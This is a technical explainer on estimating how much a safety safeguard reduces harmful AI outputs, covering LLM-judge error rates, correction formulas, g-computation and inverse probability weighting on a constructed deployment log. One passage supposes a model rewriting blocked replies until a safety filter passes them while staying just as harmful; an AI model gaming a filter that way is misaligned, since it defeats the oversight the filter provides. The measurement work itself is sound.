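The cheapest judge is a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden terms. A classifier is a model trained to score text for particular kinds of harm. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that is given a written policy and labels whether a conversation breaks it. Human reviewers are slower and cost more, so they usually review only a sample.

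Developers tend to combine automated and human review. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated action, with human reviewers who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which the company's models grade Claude's responses and human review serves as an additional check.

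Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless, so one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. In practice, careful human reviewers decide which outputs are truly harmful, and they sometimes disagree, as clinicians did when they rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI.

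### A fairly good judge on the constructed log

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In the exposed high-risk group, it correctly flags 320 of the 400 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 76 of the 7,600 harmless ones. The total is 396 flags in 8,000 conversations, or 4.95%. This is close to the true rate of 5% because the 80 misses and 76 false alarms nearly cancel. In the unexposed high-risk group, the same judge misses 40 harmful outputs but raises only 18 false alarms, so most of the misses are not offset.

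| Risk level | Safeguard | True rate of harm | Rate according to the judge | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | On | 5% | 4.95% | 81% |
| High | Off | 10% | 8.90% | 90% |
| Low | On | 0.1% | 1.08% | 7% |
| Low | Off | 0.2% | 1.16% | 14% |

In low-risk traffic, the safeguard halves the true rate of harm, but the measured rate falls by only about 7%. The judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations whether or not the safeguard is on. That is five to ten times the true rate of harm, so most of the conversations it flags are harmless.

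A short derivation shows how much of the effect survives. If p is the true rate in a group, the judge's rate m is

m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

When the judge is equally accurate in both groups, the term (1 − specificity) is the same in both and disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

m₁ − m₀ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

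The multiplier, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.79 for this judge. It reduces the 5-point difference in high-risk traffic to 3.95 points and changes the average effect from −0.59 to −0.47 points. Equal error rates shrink a risk difference toward zero but cannot reverse it if the judge does better than guessing.

Ratios lack this protection because the false positives stay in both rates. The judge's overall rate would be 1.47% with the safeguard everywhere and 1.93% with it nowhere, so a true reduction of 50% would look like 24%. A judge that missed half of the harmful outputs but raised no false alarms would still show the 50% reduction. When harm is rare, specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity for estimating a percentage reduction.

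### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

Assuming that a judge has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity is not pessimistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

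These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so an analyst can't use them as sensitivity and specificity without adjustment. If the stronger classifier finds 90% of truly harmful conversations, and self-assessment misses everything the classifier misses, self-assessment's true sensitivity is 78% of 90%, or about 70%. The two probably do miss some of the same conversations. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), explains that Claude learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can't detect what that model couldn't. The comparison can also understate self-assessment's accuracy, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment recognises counts as a false positive. Some such conversations probably exist, since Zhang and colleagues credit the method with revealing large-scale misuse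 that other methods had not identified.

The flag also describes the request, and a separate field records whether Claude refused. A safeguard that works by refusing dangerous requests might therefore leave the number of flags unchanged. To measure harmful outputs, an analyst would at least have to exclude the flagged conversations in which Claude refused, then check whether the remaining replies gave harmful help.

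### Errors that differ between the groups

The rule that errors only shrink a difference fails if the judge is more accurate in one group than in the other. Suppose a safeguard has no effect at all, so that the true rate p is the same in both groups. The judge then produces a difference of

m₁ − m₀ = (sensitivity₁ − sensitivity₀) × p + (false-positive rate₁ − false-positive rate₀) × (1 − p)

When harm is rare, false positives cause almost all of this error. Suppose the true rate of harm in low-risk traffic is 0.2% in both groups, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations without the safeguard but only 0.5% with it. The measured rates are then 1.16% and 0.66%, so the safeguard appears to cut harm by 43% when it has no effect. This gap of half a percentage point is nearly as large as the true effect in the constructed log.

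This can happen when the judge can tell that the safeguard acted, for instance from the notice Anthropic shows users when Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that reads the notice might treat the conversation as already dealt with, or might take the notice as a sign of danger and become stricter. Removing the notice and the model's name before labelling helps, but in some conversations a refusal or a weaker model's style will still reveal that the safeguard acted.

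Having each model assess its own conversations would add another problem, because a safeguard that switches models would also switch judges. 凤凰网 reports that sensitivity, measured at a 1% false-positive rate, rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. If the true rate of harm were 10% in both groups, judges with those sensitivities and that false-positive rate would give measured rates of 2.5% and 10.5%. The gap in sensitivity between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is presumably much smaller, but an analyst should still use one fixed judge to label both groups.

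The error is worse still when a developer uses the same classifier to block harmful replies and later to count the ones that remain. The classifier has already labeled every reply that got through as harmless, so the count is zero. The developer would miss the 400 harmful outputs that got past the safeguard in the exposed high-risk group, and a safeguard that halves harm would seem to eliminate it. The apparent reduction would also be 100% if the safeguard had no effect, for example if the filter made the model rewrite each blocked reply until it passed, and the rewrites were just as harmful but worded differently.

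### Correcting the rates with known error rates

If an analyst knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the equation for m can be solved for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For exposed high-risk conversations, the formula gives (0.0495 − 0.01)/0.79 = 0.05, the true 5%. It also recovers the true rates in the other three groups, and averaging over the two risk levels gives the correct effect of −0.59 points. The formula requires a positive denominator, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as the judge doing better than random guessing.

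The error rates used in the correction must themselves be estimated. If an audit put the specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate for exposed low-risk conversations would be −0.03%, which is impossible, and the unexposed rate would be 0.07%. The difference would still be about 0.1 points, because the same mistake affects both rates, but their ratio would be meaningless. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 human-reviewed harmless conversations.

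Published attempts have had this problem with much smaller audits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions for real customers. The judge found only about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula cannot recover any defects when there are no flags.

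Estimating the error rates once and applying them to both groups saves labelling, but it can bias the comparison if the rates differ between groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this for comparisons between two language models, which raise the same issue as comparisons between exposed and unexposed conversations. On mathematics questions, a judge built on Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, so sharing the error rates looked reasonable. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. The mismatch is divided by J, so it causes a larger error when the judge is weak. In the case study, sharing the error rates produced one estimate that was confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

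Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, along with an interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small audit will produce one almost regardless of the true difference. For a safeguard, this means auditing exposed and unexposed conversations separately, ideally at each risk level.

### Correcting the rates with an audited sample

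Prediction-powered inference does not need sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of conversations from a group, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from the judge's rate in the rest:

estimate = judge's rate in the unaudited conversations − (judge's rate − human rate in the audited ones)

Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 of the 9,000 exposed low-risk conversations. On average, they would find one harmful output in this sample, while the judge would flag 10.8. Subtracting the difference, 0.98 percentage points, from the judge's rate of 1.08% gives the true rate of 0.1%. If the analyst makes this correction separately for each group, the estimate is not biased when the judge's error rates differ between groups.

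Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also analysed a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Their formulas give the following standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) for the constructed log, with 1,000 audited conversations in each group.

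| Method | Exposed, high-risk (true rate 5%) | Exposed, low-risk (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | 0.69 points | 0.10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.62 points | 0.43 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.51 points | 0.34 points |
| PPI++ | 0.46 points | 0.10 points |

Using the judge makes the estimate more precise in high-risk traffic. In low-risk traffic, it makes the estimate more than three times as uncertain as using the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add noise that the audit then has to remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.07. Even then, the standard error is as large as the harm rate, so 1,000 audits are far too few to show that the safeguard halves harm in low-risk conversations.

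Reviewers could use their time better by reading everything the judge flags. Across the whole constructed log that is about 1,609 conversations, of which 617 are truly harmful. Discarding the false alarms raises the specificity to 100%, and the estimates again show the halving at both risk levels, provided the judge is equally sensitive with and without the safeguard. Equal sensitivity is harder to check because the 154 harmful outputs the judge missed are scattered among more than 98,000 unflagged conversations, so the reviewers also need a weighted random sample of those conversations. They should not see the judge's verdict or whether the safeguard was on. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls human labels toward it.

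Prediction-powered inference depends on the audited conversations being representative. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) held the true rate at 50% in the data of interest and varied it from 25% to 75% in the audited data. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but Rogan–Gladen did not, because the judge's error rates were the same in both datasets. A developer who reuses an audit of deliberately dangerous test prompts faces roughly the same problem. The judge's error rates may well also differ between test prompts and real traffic, in which case neither method is reliable.

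### Uncertainty about the judge

An interval around a corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate as approximately

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations that only the judge labelled, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations in the audit. Labelling more conversations with the judge shrinks only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human labels.

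An analyst who treats the error rates as known keeps only the first term. With the audits of 1,000 conversations above, the interval for the exposed high-risk group would then be about half as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 70% of the time. In the exposed low-risk group, coverage would be roughly 50%.

Skipping the correction is worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 audited ones, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals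 had coverage of 95 to 99% for six models. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges tested there produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

Resampling can produce the interval without a derived formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In an audit, the judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then drew 82 papers at random with replacement 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the audit counts and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the 10,000 results reflects both the limited number of papers and the limited size of the audit. For a deployment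 log, the analyst would resample users or conversations instead of papers and draw separate error rates for the exposed and unexposed groups.

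## G-computation: predicting every conversation with and without the safeguard

Even with labels for harm, or corrected rates, an analyst still has to remove the confounding. G-computation does this by modelling the outcome. The analyst estimates how often each kind of conversation ends in harm with the safeguard and without it, then averages both sets of rates over the same conversations, so the mix of risk is the same in both averages.

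### The formula and its assumptions

Write L for the recorded features of a conversation, such as its risk level. The formula for the average effect is

ATE = E[ E(Y | A=1, L) − E(Y | A=0, L) ]

The inner averages are rates of harm among conversations with the same features. The outer average is taken over all the conversations in the log, whether or not they were exposed to the safeguard.

The effect is defined by potential outcomes, while the right-hand side contains only things the log records. Zivich and Lu derive one from the other line by line. For an exposure a, which is 1 or 0:

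E[Y(a)] = E[ E(Y(a) | L) ]

= E[ E(Y(a) | A=a, L) ]

= E[ E(Y | A=a, L) ]

The first line holds by arithmetic, because an overall rate is always the average of the rates within each kind of conversation. The second line replaces all conversations of one kind with only those that had exposure a. This step is valid if the log contains every confounder and there is overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation includes some with exposure a. The third line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, which requires a well-defined safeguard and no spillover.

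Zivich and Lu's version adds a step for people who left the study before anyone recorded their outcome. Unlabelled conversations are the equivalent in a log. An analyst can estimate the rates of harm from the labelled conversations and then average over all conversations, labelled or not, provided that labelled and unlabelled conversations with the same exposure and features are equally likely to be harmful.

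### The calculation by hand

The constructed log has only two kinds of conversation, so counting is enough. High-risk conversations make up 10% of the log and low-risk ones 90%:

Safeguard on everywhere: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%

Safeguard off everywhere: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 1.18%

The difference is −0.59 percentage points, and the ratio is one half, as it should be. The high-risk rate has the same weight, 10%, in both averages, unlike in the simple comparison.

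For the effect on the exposed, the four rates stay the same and the weights become the shares among the 17,000 exposed conversations:

Safeguard on: (8/17) × 5% + (9/17) × 0.1% = 2.41%

Safeguard off: (8/17) × 10% + (9/17) × 0.2% = 4.81%

The first figure is the observed rate of harm in the exposed group, so only the second is a prediction. The average effect also combines observations and predictions. Of the 1,180 harmful outputs expected with the safeguard off everywhere, 362 were observed in the unexposed conversations and 818 are predicted for the exposed ones. Of those 818, 800 come from applying the 10% rate seen in 2,000 unexposed high-risk conversations to the 8,000 exposed ones. The estimate therefore depends heavily on those 2,000 conversations, which are 2% of the log. *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Liu and Chu,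 2025) explains that the estimate splits in the same way when an ordinary logistic regression supplies the predictions.

### Where the method comes from

Vansteelandt and Keiding (2011), in *Invited commentary*, point out that g-computation for a single exposure is a form of standardisation that epidemiologists had used for decades before the name "g-computation" existed.

James Robins introduced g-computation in 1986 for a harder problem, exposures that last for years. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* considers workers exposed to a hazard at work. Disabled workers tend to leave, which ends their exposure. Leaving therefore predicts death and also determines later exposure, so standard analyses can underestimate the hazard whether or not they adjust for leaving. Robins reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an increase in deaths, including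 from lung cancer, that standard methods had missed. A safeguard that switches on partway through a conversation raises the same difficulty.

For a single exposure, the usual practical procedure comes from Snowden, Rose and Mortimer (2011), who demonstrated it step by step on simulated data and compared it with traditional regression.

### The recipe with many features

A real log might record the product, language, account age, topic, date and a continuous risk score, which gives far too many combinations to count one by one. A model then takes the place of the counts:

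1. Fit a model that predicts harm from exposure and the features, such as a logistic regression.
2. Set exposure to "on" for every conversation, leave the features as they are, and predict the probability of harm.
3. Set exposure to "off" for every conversation and predict again.
4. Average each set of predictions and subtract. For the effect on the exposed, average over the exposed conversations only.

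The model should normally include interactions between exposure and the features, so that the safeguard's estimated effect can vary between kinds of conversation. Zivich and Lu prefer either this or fitting separate models to the exposed and unexposed groups, because these approaches require weaker assumptions. In a logistic regression without interactions, the safeguard multiplies the odds of harm by the same number in every conversation.

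Analysts often skip the last three steps and report the exposure coefficient from the regression, which is the logarithm of an odds ratio. For high-risk conversations in the constructed log, the odds of harm fall from 0.111 to 0.053, so the odds ratio is 0.47 and the coefficient is −0.75. To work out from this coefficient how many harmful outputs the safeguard prevents, a reader would also need the rate of harm without the safeguard.

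The odds ratio for a whole population can also differ from the odds ratio within its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same odds ratio and there is no confounding. Suppose half of a set of test prompts produce harm 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and a safeguard divides the odds of harm by four in both halves. The rates fall to 50% and 5.9%, so the overall rate falls from 50% to 27.9%, which divides the overall odds by only 2.6. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. They call the effect on the whole population marginal and the effect within each kind of conversation conditional.

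The conditional odds ratio also depends on which features are in the model, so two teams that adjust for different features can report different coefficients even if neither made a mistake. *Parametric G‐computation for compatible indirect treatment comparisons with limited individual patient data* (Remiro‐Azócar, Heath and Baio, 2022) describes this problem for comparisons between drug trials. The discrepancy is small when harm is rare. In the constructed log, the odds ratios are 0.474 for high-risk conversations, 0.499 for low-risk ones and 0.497 overall.

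### A wrong model can look right

If the model has the wrong form, the estimate is biased, often with no sign of this in the output. Suppose the safeguard in the constructed log had no effect on low-risk conversations, so that 18 of the 9,000 exposed to it were harmful instead of 9. The table shows the estimates, in percentage points, that three outcome models would produce from the original log and from this altered one.

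| Outcome model | Original log: ATE | Original log: effect on the unexposed | Altered log: ATE | Altered log: effect on the unexposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True effect | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Logistic with interaction | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| Logistic without interaction | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| Linear without interaction | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

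The linear model assumes that the safeguard removes the same number of percentage points everywhere. In the original log its estimate is −0.91, the same as with overlap weights, because it also gives most weight to conversations whose exposure was uncertain. The model predicts a negative rate of harm for exposed low-risk conversations, which is at least a warning sign.

Errors in the logistic model without an interaction are harder to notice. The model does well on the original log, where the odds ratios at the two risk levels are almost equal. On the altered log it still fits a single odds ratio to both levels. That ratio is about 0.51, mainly because most of the harmful outputs are in high-risk conversations, so the model predicts that the safeguard halves harm in low-risk conversations too. All its predicted rates are plausible, and its average effect is only slightly off. But a developer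 using it to decide whether to extend the safeguard would expect to prevent 173 harmful outputs among the unexposed conversations, when the true number is 100.

Papers on g-computation often describe it as robust to a wrong outcome model, and in large randomised trials it is. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) explains why. An ordinary logistic regression that includes treatment always reproduces the observed rate in each treatment group. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix of patients, so getting the average right for one group also gets it right for all patients. In a deployment log, the exposed conversations have a different mix from the rest, so getting the average right for each group no longer ensures that it is right for all conversations.

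Adding more interactions and curves makes the model less likely to have the wrong form, but each addition means another quantity to estimate. For trials, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the bias that grows with both the number of parameters and the largest gap between the model and the truth. A flexible model may reduce that gap while increasing the number of parameters.

### Predictions where there are no data

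The model still produces an estimate where overlap fails. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores 0.80 or more. Among unblocked requests, 0.2% of those that score 0.5 lead to harm (80 of 40,000), as do 0.4% of those that score 0.7 (160 of 40,000). A logistic regression on the score would extrapolate to 0.8% at a score of 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.2%. With ten times as many requests at each score, the interval would narrow to about 0.7% to 0.9%. The true rate at 0.9 could still be 10%, because none of the extra requests has that score.

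The interval is narrow because it allows for error in the slope but not for a change in the trend. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) compares extrapolation with supplying an explicit model for the region without data, and concludes that extrapolation amounts to being certain that the fitted model is true there.

Simulations show the same thing with other estimators. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) estimated effects for a subgroup without overlap and for people with overlap. The subgroup's intervals, which ideally would have been very wide, were tighter than the others and had much lower coverage. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) found that standard intervals were generally narrower than intervals that allowed for extrapolation, although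 unstable weights sometimes reversed this.

Remiro‐Azócar and colleagues count extrapolation as an advantage in their field, where overlap is often poor and the alternative, weighting, would rely very heavily on a few patients. In their simulations, g-computation was more precise and more accurate than weighting, especially when overlap was poor. However, extrapolation assumes that the model is right in the region without data, and we cannot check that assumption with the data.

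Extrapolation is easier to justify when the gap in the data arose by chance. *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology* treats g-computation as standardisation to the total sample, and a sample can easily lack a few combinations of features. Léger, Chatton and colleagues, in *Causal inference in case of near‐violation of positivity*, note that this happens mostly when exposure is uncommon or the sample is small. A safeguard that runs on 1% of traffic may by chance have no exposed conversations in Portuguese about tax. The model can predict the missing outcomes from Portuguese conversations on other subjects and from tax questions in Spanish. When a fixed threshold creates the gap, there is data on only one side of it, and the conversations on the other side are usually the dangerous ones.

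### Rare harm

Even a large log can contain very few harmful outputs for fitting an outcome model. In the constructed log, for example, the exposed low-risk conversations include only nine.

Suppose one low-risk topic has 20 exposed conversations and 2,000 unexposed ones. If one of the 20 is harmful, a model with a separate effect for that topic predicts a 5% rate with the safeguard on. It therefore predicts 100 harmful outputs among the unexposed conversations, when the true expected number is two. If none of the 20 is harmful, the predicted rate is zero. The fitting procedure then keeps pushing a coefficient towards minus infinity, and the software may stop with a warning or print an enormous number. This problem is called separation and, according to *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), occurs when some combination of features predicts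 the outcome perfectly.

A common remedy is Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. It also pulls predicted probabilities towards one half, which matters a great deal when the true rate is 0.1%. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that in a simple two-by-two table the penalty is equivalent to adding half an observation to each cell. In the paper's example, the predicted probability is 5.44% instead of 5% for 5 events among 100 people, and 25% instead of 20% for 1 event among 5 people.

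In the constructed log, the effect of the penalty depends on how finely the analyst divides the conversations. With only the two risk levels, the penalty changes the exposed low-risk count from 9 harmful outputs in 9,000 conversations to 9.5 in 9,001, or 0.106%, and the safeguard appears to cut low-risk harm by 47% instead of 50%. If the analyst instead splits the low-risk conversations into ten equal topics, each with its own rate with and without the safeguard, each topic has on average 0.9 harmful outputs in 900 exposed conversations. The penalty turns this into 1.4 in 901, or 0.155%. The unexposed rate barely changes, at 0.206%, so the apparent reduction falls to 25%.

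Puhr and colleagues' FLIC correction re-estimates the model's intercept so that the average prediction equals the observed rate. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences* directly replaces the usual outcome model with a Firth model that uses FLIC. But changing the intercept shifts all predictions together. With ten low-risk topics and a separate model for the exposed conversations, FLIC would restore the predicted total of harmful outputs in the exposed conversations to 409, but the model would still predict nearly 14 of them in low-risk conversations instead of nine.

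Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty in simulated trials with 60 to 180 people. It improved the coverage of intervals for the difference in rates, but it also made the treatment look less effective than it was. Their corrected estimators removed most of that bias, but they derived these estimators for randomised trials. Even without a penalty, having many features relative to the data makes the usual standard errors too small, as Alene and colleagues found with 40 features and 200 patients. For a deployment log, merging topics or adjusting only for the router's risk score will often help more than a more sophisticated penalty.

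### Which features to include

Chatton, Le Borgne and colleagues (2020) compared different choices of features in *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference*. They simulated nine yes-or-no features, some of which affected treatment, some the outcome and some both. They tried four sets of these features with four estimators, at sample sizes from 100 to 2,000, and generated 10,000 datasets for each scenario. The table gives the g-computation results for the average effect with 500 people and a treatment that doubled the odds of the outcome. Power is the share of datasets in which the analysis detected the effect.

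| Features in the outcome model | Power | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| All causes of the outcome | 81.1% | 94.8% |
| All nine features | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Only causes of both treatment and outcome | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| All causes of treatment | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Bias was close to zero with all four sets because each contained every confounder. The precision of the estimates differed between sets, which supports the earlier advice to include features that predict harm and leave out those that affect only exposure.

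Leaving out a real confounder was far worse. When Chatton and colleagues omitted one with a strong effect, the smallest bias was 0.456 on the log-odds scale, against a true effect of 0.492. When it is unclear whether a feature recorded before the safeguard decision affects harm, including it is usually safer than leaving it out, at least when harmful outputs are plentiful.

These simulations tested g-computation under favorable conditions. The outcome occurred in about half of the people, and the logistic model had the same form as the process that generated the data. The simulations are good evidence about how to choose features, but they don't show how well the method works when harm is rare or the model is wrong.

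### Checks to ask for

An ordinary logistic regression with an exposure term automatically matches the observed harm rate in the exposed group, so a developer who reports 2.41% for both the predicted and observed rates may still have a poor model. It is more useful to compare predicted and observed harmful outputs for each combination of exposure and an important feature, preferably in conversations not used to fit the model. In the altered log, the logistic model without an interaction matches the total for each exposure group and for each risk level. The problem appears only in the exposed low-risk cell, where the model predicts 9.6 harmful outputs and the log contains 18. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, so an analyst who checks dozens of cells could easily dismiss it.

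The most important cells are those that represent many other conversations. When estimating the effect on the exposed, these are the cells of unexposed conversations that most resemble exposed ones, so it is worth checking how many harmful outputs they contain.

A reader can also ask for the estimate under several reasonable models, such as separate models for the two groups, models with broader or narrower topics, and a method based on decision trees. If the results range from −0.3 to −0.9 points, the interval from any single model is too narrow. Agreement among the models is less informative than disagreement, because they all lack the same unrecorded confounders and may extrapolate in similar ways. To check how much the estimate depends on extrapolation, the developer should also repeat the analysis without the conversations that have no close counterpart in the other group, and report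 both estimates, the number of conversations dropped, and their predicted share of the harm.

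## Inverse probability weighting and its combination with g-computation

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) requires a model of exposure, whereas g-computation requires a model of harm. The constructed log contains 17,000 exposed conversations but only 771 harmful outputs, so an analyst has much more data for learning when the safeguard comes on than when an output is harmful.

### Rebuilding the whole population from one group

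The safeguard came on in 8,000 of the 10,000 high-risk conversations. If each of those 8,000 counts as 1.25 conversations (1 divided by 0.8), together they represent all 10,000. It came on in only 9,000 of the 90,000 low-risk conversations, so each of those has to count as 10. Each unexposed conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being unexposed.

| Risk level | Safeguard | Conversations | Weight | Weighted conversations | Harmful outputs | Weighted harmful outputs |
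|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | On | 8,000 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Low | On | 9,000 | 10 | 90,000 | 9 | 90 |
| High | Off | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Low | Off | 81,000 | 1.11 | 90,000 | 162 | 180 |

The weighted totals are 590 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations with the safeguard and 1,180 without it, which gives the correct effect of −0.59 percentage points. In the weighted data, 10% of each group is high-risk, so risk level no longer predicts exposure and cannot distort the comparison.

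The general argument takes one line of algebra. Write e(L) for the propensity score of a conversation with features L:

E[ A × Y / e(L) ] = E[ E(A | L) × E(Y(1) | L) / e(L) ] = E[ E(Y(1) | L) ] = E[Y(1)]

The first step replaces Y with Y(1) and requires the log to contain every confounder, as in the derivation of g-computation. E(A | L) is the propensity score, so it cancels the e(L) in the denominator, provided overlap holds.

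When an analyst can count every kind of conversation, as here, weighting and g-computation always give the same answer. They differ only when models replace the counts.

### Plain and normalised estimators

The plain version divides the weighted harmful outputs by the number of conversations in the log, n:

rate with the safeguard on = (1/n) × sum of A × Y / e(L)

rate with the safeguard off = (1/n) × sum of (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(L))

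This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who proposed it for surveys in 1952. The normalised or Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead:

rate with the safeguard on = [sum of A × Y / e(L)] / [sum of A / e(L)]

In the constructed log, the weights in each group add up to exactly 100,000, so the plain and normalised estimators agree. They usually differ when the propensities are estimated, and Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, note that normalising often makes the estimate more precise. Normalising also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes, which the plain estimator can leave. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer, describe a simulated sample of 1,000 in which one unit had an estimated propensity below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been yes-or-no and that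 unit's outcome had been "yes", the plain estimator would have put the rate above 1,700%.

For the effect on the exposed (ATT), exposed conversations keep a weight of 1 and unexposed ones get e(L)/(1 − e(L)), which makes the unexposed group resemble the exposed one. In the constructed log, unexposed conversations get a weight of 4 if they are high-risk and 0.11 if they are low-risk. After weighting, the 362 harmful outputs in unexposed conversations count as 818 in 17,000 conversations, or 4.81%. Subtracting this from the 2.41% observed in the exposed group gives the correct effect of −2.41 points.

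### How many conversations the weighted ones are worth

Unequal weights waste information, because a few conversations end up speaking for many. A common summary is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the exposed group:

(8,000 × 1.25 + 9,000 × 10)² / (8,000 × 1.25² + 9,000 × 10²) = 100,000² / 912,500 ≈ 10,960

So 17,000 exposed conversations count as about 10,960. The 83,000 unexposed ones count as about 66,700.

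Effective sample sizes can mislead when harm is rare, because they depend only on the weights and not on where the harm occurs. In the exposed group, the nine harmful outputs in low-risk conversations account for 90 of the weighted total of 590. Their count would typically vary by three by chance, which changes the weighted total by 30. In the unexposed group, the 200 high-risk harmful outputs account for 1,000 of the 1,180. Their count would typically vary by about 13, which changes the total by 67. The unexposed group therefore contributes more of the uncertainty, despite its much larger effective sample size.

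Weights also multiply labelling errors. A judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 90 exposed low-risk conversations. With a weight of 10 each, these would add 900 false harmful outputs to a true total of 590. Reviewers with limited time should start with the flagged conversations that have the largest weights.

Weighting does not solve the problem of thin data either. In the earlier example of a topic with 20 exposed and 2,000 unexposed conversations, each exposed conversation gets a weight of 101. A single harmful output among the 20 would therefore count as 101 harmful outputs, the same number that g-computation with a separate effect for that topic would predict.

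### What capping the weights costs

Analysts who meet very large weights often cap them. Suppose one caps the exposed group's weights at 5. The high-risk weight of 1.25 is unaffected, but the low-risk weight falls from 10 to 5, and the normalised rate of harm becomes

(400 × 1.25 + 9 × 5) / (8,000 × 1.25 + 9,000 × 5) = 545 / 55,000 = 0.99%

instead of 0.59%. The unexposed rate stays at 1.18%, so the estimated reduction shrinks from 0.59 to 0.19 points. The cap has raised the high-risk share of the weighted exposed group from 10% to 18%, which lets some of the confounding back in. A cap of 2 would bring back so much of it that the safeguard would appear to increase harm.

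The benefit is small by comparison, since a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size only from about 10,960 to 12,740. The direction of the error also depends on the estimator. The plain version divides the same 545 by 100,000 and slightly overstates the reduction, giving 0.64 points.

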